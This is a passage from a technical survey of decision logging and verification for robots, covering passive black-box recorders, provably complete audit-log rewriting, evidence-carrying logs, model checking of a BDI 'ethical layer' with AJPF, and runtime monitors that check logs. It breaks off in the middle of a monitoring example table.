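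Sending the recorded data in one direction is not enough to satisfy the formula. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021), Winfield describes a test in which the recorder sends a simulated ePuck a dummy message once a second, and the robot replies with 64 bytes of data. If the robot's control program answered these requests itself, a faulty recorder sending thousands of them could delay the steering. Winfield expects a recorder inside the robot would probably work differently, for example by reading shared memory, but an external one would work much like the test version. A safer design has the robot send its data unprompted and never wait for a reply. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a "Robotic Black Box" by Mitrevski and colleagues, an isolated component that listens to the robot's internal messages and logs them.

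The formula also depends on what counts as behaviour. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the tracing tool for ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, adds an average delay of 3.3 microseconds. If behaviour includes the exact time of each motor command, even this delay breaks the requirement. A practical version would allow each command to be late by up to a stated time. Proving it would require a maximum delay, because an average does not rule out an occasional long one. A recorder can also change behaviour by sharing the robot's battery. It drains the battery slightly faster, so a robot that stops at 10 per cent charge will stop a little sooner. The engineer must either give the recorder its own battery or treat the charge level as an input, which leaves the effect outside the proof.

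A passive recorder can't make the robot wait, so guaranteeing a complete log also requires proving that the recorder can always accept records as fast as the robot can send them.

### When the robot reads its own log

Winfield and colleagues list four benefits of a standard EBB, including that a robot could use it to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" In a footnote, they acknowledge that the robot's control system would then need access to its own EBB, which would violate passivity. The formula shows why, since the robot's behaviour could differ on the same inputs. With a working recorder, the robot might answer that it saw an obstacle, and with an empty one, it might answer that it doesn't know.

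The project can't easily drop this feature, because UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy* presents the EBB as a way for a robot to produce an account of its own actions. But the feature weakens the log as independent evidence. If the control program can read the log, a damaged record could affect the robot's movements as well as its speech. The robot's answer may also go into the log as a text reply, and an investigator might mistake it for separate confirmation of the record it came from. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* (2024), advise investigators not to take a robot's own account at face value.

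The simplest remedy is a separate reader, such as a phone app, that works from a copy of the log and cannot send anything to the robot. The robot then satisfies the original formula if the one-way connection works. The user may still act differently after hearing the explanation, but the robot receives those actions as ordinary input.

If the answer has to come from the robot's own loudspeaker, the engineer could settle for a weaker guarantee that the recorder may affect explanations but never movements or other decisions. The explanation software would need to be separate from the control program. Even then, the robot's microphone might pick up its own voice, so a robot that said "I heard you say halt" might halt in response. Alternatively, the control program could keep its own short memory of recent decisions and answer from that. This keeps the recorder passive and lets investigators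 compare the two records, although the user might hear an explanation that doesn't match the log.

Passivity also forbids a robot from stopping because its recorder has failed, which some people may not accept. Salvini and colleagues cite a survey about self-driving cars in which 73% of respondents expected a ban on driving for software that cannot recall the details of a collision. A car that enforced such a ban itself would have to respond to the state of its recorder, which passivity would not allow. One compromise is to check the recorder before each journey and require passivity only once the car has set off. If the recorder failed on the way, the car would keep driving and the log would be incomplete from that point on.

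## Making programs write complete logs by construction

When programmers write logging code by hand, one forgotten statement leaves a gap in the log of every run that reaches that point. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues cite research that found that major medical records systems logged too little to show whether hospitals complied with US health privacy law. According to the 2016 paper *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, machines, including computers that control physical equipment, should also produce sound, complete and tamper-proof recordings.

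Three methods do some of this work for the programmer. Automatic rewriting inserts the logging code, type checking rejects programs that lack the evidence they need, and evidence-based audit stores each log entry with a proof that the decision was permitted.

### Rewriting the program

The algorithm by Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues takes a program and a logging specification, and returns a new program that does the same things and also writes the log. Suppose the corridor robot has to log every emergency stop with the reading that triggered it, and its control program contains two functions (named pieces of code):

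- check(d) receives a distance d in centimetres from the sensor and, if d is below 20, calls stop(d).
- stop(d) cuts the power to the motors.

The engineer writes the rule in logic:

Call(t, stop, d) ⟹ LoggedCall(t, stop, d)

If the program calls `stop` at time t with distance d, the log must contain that call. To enforce this rule, the algorithm inserts two commands at the start of `stop`. The first, `callEvent`, registers that the call has happened. The second, `emit`, determines whether the rule requires an entry and adds one if it does. The function cuts the power only after both commands have run. If the sensor reads 35 and then 15, the program calls `check` twice and `stop` once, and the log gains one entry, with the distance 15.

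Because the new commands are inside `stop`, they run whichever part of the program calls it. A programmer who later adds another call doesn't have to remember to log it. But code that cut the motor power directly, or an emergency button wired to the battery, would stop the robot without adding a log entry.

Rules can also depend on earlier calls, known as triggers, such as breaking the glass in the hospital. The algorithm therefore puts callEvent into the trigger function as well, and emit searches the stored calls. If an engineer made check a trigger for the robot, the log would hold only stops that followed a reading below 20. It would omit any stops called by an operator's remote control, but it would still be sound and complete for the rule.

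An entry records the time and arguments of the logged call but nothing from its triggers, so the program has to pass the reading to `stop` for the log to include it. If the program passes the wrong value, the log could give a false reason for stopping. Suppose the robot stops when the median of its last three readings is below 20, but passes only the latest reading to `stop`. After readings of 12, 15 and 35, the median is 15, so the robot stops, but the log gives the distance as 35. Rewriting guarantees that the log matches what the program passed to `stop`, but somebody still has to check that the program passed the right value.

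### What the algorithm's designers had to prove

Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues prove that the algorithm preserves behaviour and that the log is sound and complete for every run of the original program. Preserving behaviour means that for every run of the original program, the rewritten program has a run that reaches the same point, apart from the logging commands, and vice versa.

Neither result implies the other. An algorithm that returned every program unchanged would preserve behaviour but log nothing. Another algorithm could produce a robot that did everything the original did, with a perfect log, but also sometimes drove down the corridor when the original never would. The proof about the log doesn't exclude this, because it covers only runs that the original program could have produced, but the "vice versa" in the proof about behaviour does.

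In the small model language that both proofs use, the log is sound because only emit can add an entry, and it does so only when the rule requires one. The log is complete because every call to the logged function runs emit, and by then every earlier trigger has stored its own call. The rules are also restricted to a form for which emit's search always finishes.

Logging takes no time in the model, so the proof about behaviour sets no limit on real delays. If emit took 50 milliseconds, a robot moving at one metre per second would travel another five centimetres before the stop function cut the power. An engineer could put the logging after the power cut, but this would need a new proof, and a crash between the two steps would lose the entry.

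### The medical records system

Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues built a tool with the same design for OpenMRS, which is written in Java. An administrator writes the rules in a file separate from the program. The tool inserts logging code ahead of the relevant Java functions, the logic programming system Prolog works out which calls need entries, and a database stores the entries. The researchers also added a "break the glass" button to the user menu. Pressing it starts the logging but does not unlock any records, because they left changes to the access controls for later.

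The researchers give no figures for how much the tool slows OpenMRS or how much memory it uses, but they describe a way to save memory. For a rule such as "log every call to f after the first call to g", the tool needs to store only one call to g. The researchers prove that ignoring the other calls to g doesn't change the log. This would not help a robot whose rule had to match each stop with its own earlier reading. At ten readings a second, the program would have to store 864,000 calls a day.

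The proofs don't cover Java itself, which is far larger than the model language. Amir-Mohammadian (2017), in *A Formal Approach to Combining Prospective and Retrospective Security*, comes closer to Java by working out the rewriting for a small object-oriented language, which organises programs much as Java does.

The OpenMRS example also shows that an error in the specification can leave a log incomplete even when the tool works perfectly. The rule is meant to log patient records opened by users with a low security level, which it looks up under the name "hasSecurityLevel". But the line that gives a user called Alice her low level spells the name "hassecuritylevel", and Prolog treats the two spellings as different names. This is probably a misprint, but if an administrator used the rule as printed, the tool would log nothing that Alice did.

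### Programs with several processes

A robot usually runs several programs at once, such as one for the camera and another for the motors. *Correct Audit Logging in Concurrent Systems* (Amir-Mohammadian and Kari, 2020) extends the rewriting to processes that run at the same time and exchange messages. Suppose a rule requires an entry for a stop only if the camera process has already detected a person. The rewritten stop function requests the camera process's stored calls, waits for the reply, determines whether to add an entry, and only then stops the robot. The paper presents theorems that the rewriting preserves behaviour, produces a correct log and never leaves the system stuck.

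Waiting for that reply would be dangerous on a robot, because if the camera process had crashed, the reply would never come and the robot would keep moving. The theorems don't cover unreliable or delayed messages. For emergency stops, an engineer should choose rules that the motor process can apply by itself, like the rule for stop(d).

The model also seems to allow missing entries, despite the theorem about correct logs, because it treats calling a function and storing that call as separate steps. Suppose the camera process calls its detection function, but the motor process calls stop and receives the list of stored calls before callEvent has run. The list lacks the detection, so emit adds no entry, although the detection came first. This problem cannot arise if the detection function sends the message that makes the motor process stop, because it stores its own call before sending anything.

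Entries in this version also omit the time, and the log is a set, so identical entries merge. Two stops at a distance of 15 would leave one entry unless the program also passed a time or serial number to `stop`.

*Correct Audit Logging in Concurrent Systems with Negative Triggers* (Amir-Mohammadian, 2021) adds rules that apply only if certain events have not happened. *Instrumenting Microservices for Concurrent Audit Logging* (Ahn and Amir-Mohammadian, 2022) explains why a hospital would want them. Once a doctor has broken the glass, the original rule applies to that doctor indefinitely. A "mend the glass" command ends the emergency, and the new rule requires an entry only if the doctor has not used that command since breaking the glass.

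The tool LogInst.v2 rewrites Java programs made of several cooperating services. It first lists the entries that the log might need, then discards any for which it finds a "mend the glass" command at the relevant time. If it finds no such command, it assumes that none was given. Losing the record of a "mend the glass" command would therefore add an incorrect entry to the log, and losing the record of a "break the glass" command would leave out a required one.

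*An Implementation Model for Correct Audit Logging in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Amir-Mohammadian and Yousefi Zowj, 2024) is the version closest to robotics. Its model language describes physical motion as well as computation, using differential equations for position and speed. In the paper's example, a self-driving car's controller senses a pedestrian, assesses the danger and commands hard braking. The car then moves with its new acceleration until the controller takes over again. The rule requires logging this movement if the sensing, assessment and braking command came before it in that order.

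As written, the rule never stops applying after one hard brake, so a correct log would have to include every later stretch of driving, however ordinary. Logging the braking command itself would avoid this. Amir-Mohammadian and Yousefi Zowj present a correctness theorem for their algorithm but leave practical use for future work.

### Lost messages and different clocks

A robot that uses ROS 2 may run dozens of processes, called nodes, on several computers, with middleware carrying messages between them. Amir-Mohammadian and Kari assume that all processes share one clock and that messages arrive, but ROS 2 guarantees neither.

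ROS 2 programmers can choose "reliable" delivery, which resends lost messages, or "best effort", which does not. The standard settings for sensor data use best effort, because a new reading is usually more useful than an old one. Even with reliable delivery, a node that falls behind can lose messages when its queue fills. A recorder that subscribes to the robot's messages could therefore miss the reading of 15 that made the motor node stop.

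It is safer for the motor node to write the entry itself, using the reading it received, because the entry then doesn't depend on a second copy of the message reaching the recorder. If the sensor node also logs each reading it sends and the motor node logs each reading it receives, an investigator can tell whether a message was lost or the motor node ignored it. Amir-Mohammadian and Kari's rules cover function calls and cannot refer to messages directly. But a ROS 2 node typically handles an incoming message by calling a function, so a rule about that function would cover the message's arrival. The entries still have to reach the recorder, and numbering each node's entries separately would reveal any lost on the way.

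A correct rule can give the wrong result when clocks disagree. Suppose the clock on the camera's computer runs 50 milliseconds ahead of the motor's. The camera node detects a person at 10:00:09.000 and stamps the event 10:00:09.050. The motor node stops 30 milliseconds after the detection and stamps the stop 10:00:09.030. The timestamps put the stop before the detection, so a rule that requires an entry only if the detection came first would not require one here.

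Synchronising the clocks reduces the error but does not remove it. Another remedy is a logical clock, a counter that each node increases by one at every event and includes in every message it sends. A node that receives a number larger than its own counter moves the counter past that number. If the detection led to the stop through any chain of messages, the detection will have the lower number. A lower number doesn't prove that the detection led to the stop, because an unrelated event may also have one. To identify the reading that triggered the stop, the sensor node should give each reading a serial number, and the motor node should copy that number into its log entry.

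Nobody seems to have published an attempt to rewrite a working robot's software so that its log is provably complete, on ROS 2 or any other middleware. Robotics researchers have built logging systems with other aims. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) describes one called RobAuditor, which checks whether a robot's tasks succeeded, plans how to recover if they failed, and produces an audit trail. It works from execution traces supplied by other software on the robot, so it could not by itself guarantee that the audit trail includes events missing from those traces.

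### Checking that the evidence would convince a judge

Type checking can catch the mistake in the median example. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a logical condition added, such as "a number below 20". If stop accepted only numbers below 20, the type checker would reject a program that called stop with the latest reading without first testing that this reading was below 20.

Guts, Fournet and Zappa Nardelli (2009), in *Reliable Evidence*, use refinement types to check whether a program has enough evidence to prove a claim to an outsider. They call the outsider a judge. It is a fairly simple program that everyone involved has accepted in advance, and it examines the evidence afterwards. A program is auditable for a claim if it meets two conditions:

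- **Correctness.** The judge accepts the claim only if it is true.
- **Completeness.** Whenever the program reaches a point marked for auditing, the evidence it has there would convince the judge.

A judge that rejected everything would be correct, but no evidence could satisfy it. Completeness here concerns only the evidence for one claim, so an auditable program's log may still be incomplete in other respects.

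Their main example is an email from Alice to a server. Alice signs the text with her secret key, and the server checks the signature with her public key. If the server keeps both the text and the signature, a judge can repeat the check and confirm that Alice sent the message. Without the text, the signature may not be enough to confirm this.

In another version, Alice signs a new encryption key instead of the text, sends that key to the server in encrypted form, and uses it to encrypt the text. The server can verify that the text came from Alice, because only the two of them have the key and the server didn't write the text. This doesn't prove to a judge that Alice wrote it, because the server could have used the key to encrypt any text.

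The same problem could arise inside a robot. A sensor and a control program might authenticate their messages with a shared secret key, which takes less computation than signatures. The control program would know that a reading of 15 came from the sensor, but after an accident, the sensor's manufacturer could argue that the control program had invented it. If the sensor signed its readings with its own key, an investigator could tell whether the reading came from the sensor, though not whether it was accurate.

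The type checker verifies the email program in four steps:

1. The signing function's type requires the fact "Alice sent this text". Alice's program states this fact just before it signs, so the checker accepts the call.
2. The type of the signature-checking function guarantees that if the check succeeds, Alice sent the text, and that repeating the check on the same text and signature will succeed again.
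3. The judge accepts a claim only if the signature check succeeds, so it accepts only true claims. This establishes correctness.
4. The server's program contains a command, audit, at the point where it should have enough evidence. The type of audit requires evidence that is certain to pass the judge's check. The server has just checked the signature, so the requirement holds, which establishes completeness once somebody has shown that the judge always finishes.

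If the programmer had forgotten to check the signature, step 4 would fail and the checker would reject the program.

These results hold against attackers who control the network and run any code, provided they don't have the secret keys. If Alice's key leaks, the model treats her as having sent every possible message, so the judge would attribute forgeries to her. Similarly, someone who stole the sensor's key could forge readings that an investigator would accept.

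Guts and colleagues also applied the method to an online game in which players commit to hidden moves and then reveal them. The program has 420 lines of code and 280 lines of type declarations, and checking it took 18 seconds. The check guarantees that a winner can prove they won even if the server and all the other players collude.

Type checking shows that the server has the evidence when it reaches an audit command. The command does nothing when the program runs, so the programmer still has to save the evidence. Rewriting the program could automate this step with a rule that logs every call to audit along with its arguments.

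### Entries that carry their own proof

Some decisions depend on permission. Suppose a hospital robot may exceed its usual speed limit only if a duty nurse authorises it. An ordinary log entry might read "fast mode, authorised", and an investigator would have to trust the program that wrote it. Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based Audit*, propose logging a proof that the policy allowed the decision. For the robot, the proof could combine three statements:

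- The hospital allows duty nurses to authorise fast mode.
- The hospital lists Priya as a duty nurse.
- Priya authorises fast mode for this trip.

An investigator can check the proof with a separate program, without trusting the program that made the decision. The proof can also reveal a flaw in the policy. If a visitor had authorised fast mode, the proof would show which statement allowed it. Vaughan and colleagues add that simplifying a proof can show which policy statements were relevant.

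Their logic is called Aura, and Jia, Vaughan and colleagues (2008) build it into a programming language in *Aura*. Even an untrusted program must obey the policy and produce these proofs if it passes the type checker and reaches the protected resource through the proper interface. On the robot, that interface would be the only function that can turn on fast mode. A drawback is that Aura has to handle the proofs while the program runs. Guts and colleagues point out that their own checker discards its logical formulas after type checking, and that the programmer chooses what evidence to keep.

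A proof of permission doesn't explain why the robot acted. If a software bug turned on fast mode during a trip for which Priya had authorised it, the proof would still be valid. This method would also add little to the record of an emergency stop, which needs nobody's permission.

The three methods have different trusted bases.

| Method | What an investigator has to trust |
|---|---|
| Rewriting | The logging specification, the rewriting tool, the program that applies the rules, the compiler and the system that runs the program; with several processes, also the shared clock and message delivery |
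| Auditability by typing | The type checker and the automatic prover it uses, the cryptography, the list of public keys, a manual argument that the judge always finishes, and the programmer's code for saving the evidence |
| Evidence-based audit | The program that checks the proofs, the interface to the protected resource, and the source of each policy statement |

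## Model checking the decisions that the log records

Rewriting a program can guarantee that its log contains every emergency stop, but it cannot show whether the program stops when it should or whether the logged reason is the real one. Both are easier to establish if the program decides by explicit rules. The recorder can then log the rule behind each decision, and a model checker can test the same rules against every possible input before the robot goes into service.

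### A separate layer for choices

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a hybrid architecture with three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, and above it continuous control software handles tasks such as steering and keeping a steady speed. At the top, an agent decides what the system should do. *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, 2019) compares this agent to an aircraft's pilot. The autopilot keeps the aircraft level and on course, while the agent makes the decisions a pilot used to make, such as where to go and what to do in an emergency.

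The agent is typically a BDI agent, a program written as explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are stored data about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Rules link the three. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, the agent has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food. The matching rule sends it to the shop to buy food, then home to eat, and then adds the belief that it has eaten.

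If the recorder correctly logs the rule that fired and the beliefs that satisfied it, the logged reason is faithful, because the program acted on exactly those conditions. The reason texts in Winfield's EBB format are not guaranteed to be faithful.

The separate layer also makes model checking practical. Control software deals with a huge and possibly infinite range of positions and speeds, but the agent rarely needs exact values. Instead, the control layer reports whether a value has crossed a threshold, such as whether an obstacle is closer than 20 centimetres. Ten yes-or-no reports have only 1,024 combinations, so a model checker can try them all. Fisher and colleagues leave the control software to mathematical analysis and simulation, and the hardware to tests in real environments.

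### Right reasons and bad outcomes

A proof about the agent covers its choices but not their consequences, because the real world is too unpredictable for anyone to guarantee good outcomes. Engineers can instead prove that the agent's "actions are taken for the right reasons", as Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) put it in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*.

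Fisher and colleagues give two arguments for settling for proofs about decisions rather than outcomes. First, any model of the real world is inexact, so a proof about outcomes would hold only in the model. Second, people judge one another in a similar way. If someone considers all the information they have and competently chooses the safest option, we regard their behaviour as safe even if it turns out badly.

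Engineers can try to prove that an agent never chooses an option it believes is unsafe. If they succeed and the robot still hurts someone, an investigator can look for a false belief, a fault in another layer or a failed assumption in the proof. A log of the agent's beliefs would help show which of these happened.

Fisher and colleagues call an agent "innocent" if it causes harm only because its beliefs were inaccurate. This standard is generous. In the Tempe crash, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so an agent proven to follow a rule against driving at pedestrians could still have hit her. An agent could even be innocent of every collision because its manufacturer fitted a poor sensor. Evidence about an agent's choices is therefore useful to investigators only alongside evidence about how it forms its beliefs.

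### A robot that protects a stand-in human

Bremner and colleagues put the logging and the verification together in one robot. They added an "ethical layer" between the software that proposes tasks and the software that turns a task into movements. It has four modules:

- The Simulation Module predicts what would happen if the robot carried out each task, and scores the results.
- The Planner Module proposes extra tasks if all the original ones would let a human get too close to danger.
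- The Ethical Decision Module, a BDI agent, compares the scores and selects a task.
- The Ethical Black Box Module logs data from the other three.

The decision module follows Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics. A robot must protect humans, obey them unless this conflicts with protecting them, and protect itself unless this conflicts with either duty. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are familiar and simple but don't recommend them as a real code of ethics.

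To apply the laws, the module compares tasks first by the human's distance from danger, then by how close the robot would get to the place it was told to go, and then by the robot's own distance from danger. It moves to the next measure only if two tasks tie. Scores that are both good enough count as a tie, so that a small change in a sensor reading doesn't change the decision. If the tasks tie on all three measures, the module picks the one with the shorter walk when the human is close to danger, because the robot might fall over. When the human is farther from danger, it picks the task that gets the robot into the human's path earliest relative to the human's arrival, which leaves more room for error.

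The experiments used two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One robot stood in for the human and walked at about 2 centimetres per second. The other, with the ethical layer, walked twice as fast and reconsidered its choice about once a second. The researchers designated one object in the arena, A, as dangerous and another, B, as safe. Both robots stopped if they came within half a metre of each other, so the ethical robot could protect the "human" by getting in its way.

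| Experiment | The "human" | Ethical robot's objective | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | A, from its own controller | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stood still | A, on the human's command | Went to A |
| Saving the human | Walked towards A | B, from its own controller | Blocked the human, then went to B |
| Saving the human despite a command | Walked towards A | A, on the human's command | Blocked the human, then went to A |
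| Saving the human, with tie-breakers | Walked towards A | B, from its own controller | Blocked the human closer to A, then went to B |

Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each experiment and describe it as representative of several. The trials show that the design can work, but they don't give a success rate.

At every update, the black box logged the agent's beliefs, the rule it executed and the results of any comparisons. It also logged the robots' positions, the available tasks and their scores, with a time stamp on each item. This goes well beyond the draft EBB standard, in which even the decision field is optional.

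The researchers reconstructed each decision from these logs. In the third experiment, the robot could go to A, go to B, or try to intercept the human at one of three points along the human's path. Only the two nearer interception points would keep the human from coming within 1.5 metres of danger, the threshold for this measure. Both would bring the robot itself within 1.5 metres of danger, but the first would keep it further away, so the module chose that one.

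In the fifth experiment, the researchers reduced the danger thresholds to 1 metre. The first two points then tied on safety, and the module chose the second because the tie-breaker favoured the longer wait. An investigator would need the thresholds as well as the scores to recalculate such a choice. Bremner and colleagues don't include thresholds in their list of logged data, so a recorder should add them or identify the exact version of the software that contains them.

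### From a Python program to a model

The model checker in this work is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), an extension of Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine and backtracks until it has tried every possible execution. AJPF adds a way to state properties about an agent's beliefs and goals. If the agent's programming language runs on Java, AJPF can check the program itself, so engineers don't have to build a separate model that might differ from it.

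Robot software is often written in Python, however. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore rewrote an ePuck robot's decision software in Java and replaced its physical arena with a five-by-five grid. The robot had to keep two "humans", played by other ePucks in the physical version, from falling into a hole. In the model, the first human never fell in. In the physical experiments, the robot saved at least one of the two in only about 58% of runs, so the model's result was a poor guide to the real robot.

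To link the program and the model more closely, Bremner and colleagues wrote BDIPython, a Python library for BDI agents, and a translator that converts an agent's rules into a Java data structure for AJPF. The translator accepts only restricted rules. Conditions may combine beliefs and goals using "and", "or" and "not", and may call comparison functions of a fixed form. A rule's commands must form a sequence without loops or branches.

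Because the translator does not reproduce the Python calculations that compare two scores, the model checker supplies their results. It tries every combination of results, with and without the belief that the human is close to danger, and checks what the agent selects each time.

### Checking the three laws

Bremner and colleagues wrote one property for each of Asimov's laws. The property for the second law, obedience, is:

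□((B(current_plan(task1)) ∧ P(task2 ≺ro task1)) → P(task1 ≺hd task2))

The symbol □ means "always", B means "the agent believes" and P here means "Python has calculated". The relation ≺ro means "is better for reaching the robot's objective than", and ≺hd means "is better for keeping the human away from danger than". The property means that the robot disobeys only to protect the human. In full, it reads "It is always the case that, if the agent believes task 1 is its current task, and Python has calculated that task 2 is better for reaching the objective, then Python has calculated that task 1 is better for keeping the human away from danger."

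The property for the first law requires that the agent never select a task that leaves the human in more danger than the alternative. The property for the third law allows the agent to select the task that is riskier for itself only if that task is better for the human or the objective.

AJPF proved each of the three properties in under a minute on an ordinary desktop computer when there were two tasks, but the researchers gave up after a week when there were three.

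| | Two tasks | Three tasks, any comparison results | Three tasks, consistent comparison results |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the model | 1,192 | Not known | 1,708,076 |
| Time for each law | 43 to 52 seconds | Stopped after a week | 64 to 76 hours |

Adding one task makes such a difference because the agent compares tasks in pairs. On each of the three main measures, the first task can be better, the second can be better, or they can tie, which gives 27 combinations for one pair. Three tasks form three pairs, which have 27³, or 19,683, combinations, not counting the tie-breakers.

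Many of these combinations are impossible in practice. For example, task 1 might be better for the human than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No set of distances could produce this cycle, and it leaves no best task, so BDIPython selects nothing.

Bremner and colleagues also tried to prove a fourth property, that the agent eventually selects a task, because an agent that never selected one would satisfy all three laws. AJPF quickly found a counterexample, but it relied on an impossible combination of inconsistent comparisons. The researchers then restricted the model to consistent comparisons, which made it small enough for AJPF to prove the three laws for three tasks, and the fourth property in about three days.

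In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue that the restriction is justified because the comparisons are based on distances and times. Their proofs are informal, and no computer has checked them. They also assume that two tasks never have exactly the same score on any measure. If two tasks did tie on every measure, including the tie-breaker, neither would be best and the agent would select nothing. A runtime monitor could check assumptions like these.

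Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough, because the Planner Module adds three when it is needed. But in the rescue experiments the module compared five, the two original tasks and the three new ones. Fortunately, a short deductive argument covers any number. Suppose the module selects task x. Its rule requires x to beat every other task y in one of four ways:

1. x is better for the human.
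2. They tie for the human, and x is better for the objective.
3. They tie on both of these, and x is safer for the robot.
4. They tie on all three, and x wins the tie-breaker.

If y is better for the objective, only the first is possible, so x must be better for the human. This is the second law, which took AJPF more than 72 hours to prove for three tasks. But this argument applies to the rule as its designers describe it. AJPF worked from a translation of the program, so it could have caught the mistake if a programmer had put the comparisons in the wrong order.

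### What the proof leaves out

Bremner and colleagues believe theirs was the first formally verified ethical robot, though they add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory test. The proof did not cover most of the robot.

| Part of the system | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Rules for selecting a task | Model checking with two and three tasks |
| Python code that compares scores | Robot trials |
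| Simulation and Planner Modules | Robot trials |
| Translation from BDIPython to the model | No proof |
| Ethical Black Box Module | Robot trials |

Even for the decision module, the proof and the trials covered slightly different cases. The model assumes that a human has given the robot a command, and it includes the tie-breakers, but none of the five experiments combined a human command with the tie-breakers.

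The check therefore relies on a large trusted base: AJPF, the translator, the hand-built model of how BDIPython runs, and the assumption of consistent comparisons. The translation would be hard to prove correct because Python has no official mathematical definition, although researchers have defined large parts of it. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a model checker that works directly on Python code, or possibly a version of AJPF for Jython, which runs Python programs on Java's virtual machine. They acknowledge that their current method is slow, which is AJPF's main drawback, and lacks AJPF's main benefit of checking the program that actually runs. Other researchers can at least repeat the check, because Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) archived the files.

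What the proof means also depends on the simulation. The agent selects the task that Python has calculated to be best for the human, and this calculation assumes that the human will walk in a straight line to one of the objects. If a real person turned round or stopped halfway, the calculation could be wrong and the robot might not reach them in time, even though the agent had obeyed the first law in the sense that AJPF checked.

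None of the four properties refers to the log, so AJPF would still prove all four if the black box dropped every second entry or recorded the wrong rule each time.

### Agent verification since 2019

The translator is still available in *mcapl*, the public software package that also contains AJPF, several agent programming languages and other ethical reasoning systems.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) consider which properties engineers should prove. They point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that asking the people affected about their values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct. Properties of a recorder should be less controversial, because people who disagree about whether a robot should have obeyed an order can still agree that its log should show which rule it followed.

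The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends logging a BDI agent's deliberations and using them as continuing evidence that the system is safe. One of its eleven case studies is a robot for inspecting nuclear facilities, which engineers verify using program model checking, runtime verification and simulation. The report compares verification methods across the case studies but does not list a check of a recorder for any of them.

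Models also still differ from real machines. In another of the case studies, engineers used proofs and runtime monitors to verify software for a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Tests on physical equipment then exposed limitations in requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation.

### The missing properties of the recorder

To extend the proof to the log, engineers would have to include the recorder in what they verify. For a robot like the one built by Bremner and colleagues, they could start with six properties:

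1. Whenever the agent selects a task, the recorder stores an entry with that task and the rule that fired, within a set time.
2. Every such entry matches a selection that the agent actually made by that rule.
3. The beliefs and comparison results in the entry are the ones that the rule used.
4. If no rule applies, the recorder stores an entry showing this.
5. The robot carries out the task that the agent selected most recently.
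6. The agent selects the same tasks whatever the recorder does.

The first two express completeness and soundness for the selected tasks and rules. The third prevents the log from pairing a rule with beliefs the agent did not hold when it selected that rule. The agent updates its beliefs about once a second, so a recorder that copied them slightly too late could store the rule for a human close to danger with the belief that the human was safe. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the agent had broken its own rules.

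The fourth property would let an investigator tell whether the agent had no best task or the recorder lost an entry. The fifth connects the logged choice to what the robot does. The published rules show the agent adding a belief about its new current task, but don't show it removing the old one. If nothing else in the program removed the old belief, the robot could find two current tasks and carry out the wrong one. The sixth applies passivity to the agent's choices.

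Existing tools could handle part of this. The translator treats most commands in a rule as actions in the agent's environment. A programmer could therefore add a command to each rule that sends the recorder an entry with the task and the rule's name. If the model's environment then registered that the agent had sent the entry, AJPF could check a property such as:

□(B(current_task(task1)) → (P(sent(task1, rule1)) ∨ P(sent(task1, rule2))))

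This means that whenever the agent believes task 1 is its current task, it has sent an entry with task 1 and one of the two rules. If the rule added the belief before sending the entry, there would be a moment when the agent had a current task but the recorder had received nothing. Model checking would reveal this if the model treated the commands as separate steps, and the programmer could fix it by swapping them. If a run included several decisions, each entry would also need a serial number so that an old entry for task 1 could not satisfy the property for a new selection.

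Proving that the recorder stores every entry it receives would take more work. If the recorder has a queue with room for four entries, the queue's length can take five values, so including just the length could multiply the number of states by five. The model with three tasks would then grow to about 8.5 million states, and if the time grew in proportion, each property would take roughly two weeks to check. Including the contents of the entries would make the model larger still. The first property also needs a deadline in milliseconds, and the temporal logic used here can express the order of events but not such a deadline.

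Verifying the two parts separately would probably be better. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a method in which engineers state what each component assumes and guarantees, then verify each component by whichever technique suits it. AJPF could check that the agent sends exactly one correct entry for each decision, assuming nothing about the recorder. A deductive proof could show that the recorder stores every entry on time, assuming that entries arrive intact and no faster than a stated rate. The agent makes about one decision a second, so it should easily stay within that rate. The engineers would then have to show that the connection between the two delivers every entry, or number the entries to reveal any losses.

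## Independent monitors that check the log while the robot runs

A proof about a robot's decisions or its recorder depends on assumptions, such as that every log entry reaches the recorder. A runtime monitor can check some of these assumptions while the robot runs, and it can also check the log itself. The monitor doesn't need access to the decision-making software, so engineers can use one even when that software is too large to verify.

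### From events to a verdict

Perez, Goodloe and Dedden, in *Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot*, list five steps for an engineer: specify the property, identify the data to capture, generate a monitor from the property, write a handler that responds to violations, and install the monitor. For a decision log, a useful property is that every motor command has a matching log entry within 200 milliseconds:

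□ ∀n ∀c (command(n, c) → ◇≤200 entry(n, c))

Here n is a command's serial number and c is its content, such as "turn left". The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ◇≤200 means "at some time in the next 200 milliseconds". A monitor for this property keeps a list of commands that have no log entry yet and updates it at each event. In the example below, the recorder stores the entry for a stop command too late.

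| Time (ms) | Event | Commands still waiting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Command 41, turn left | 41 (until 200) | None yet |
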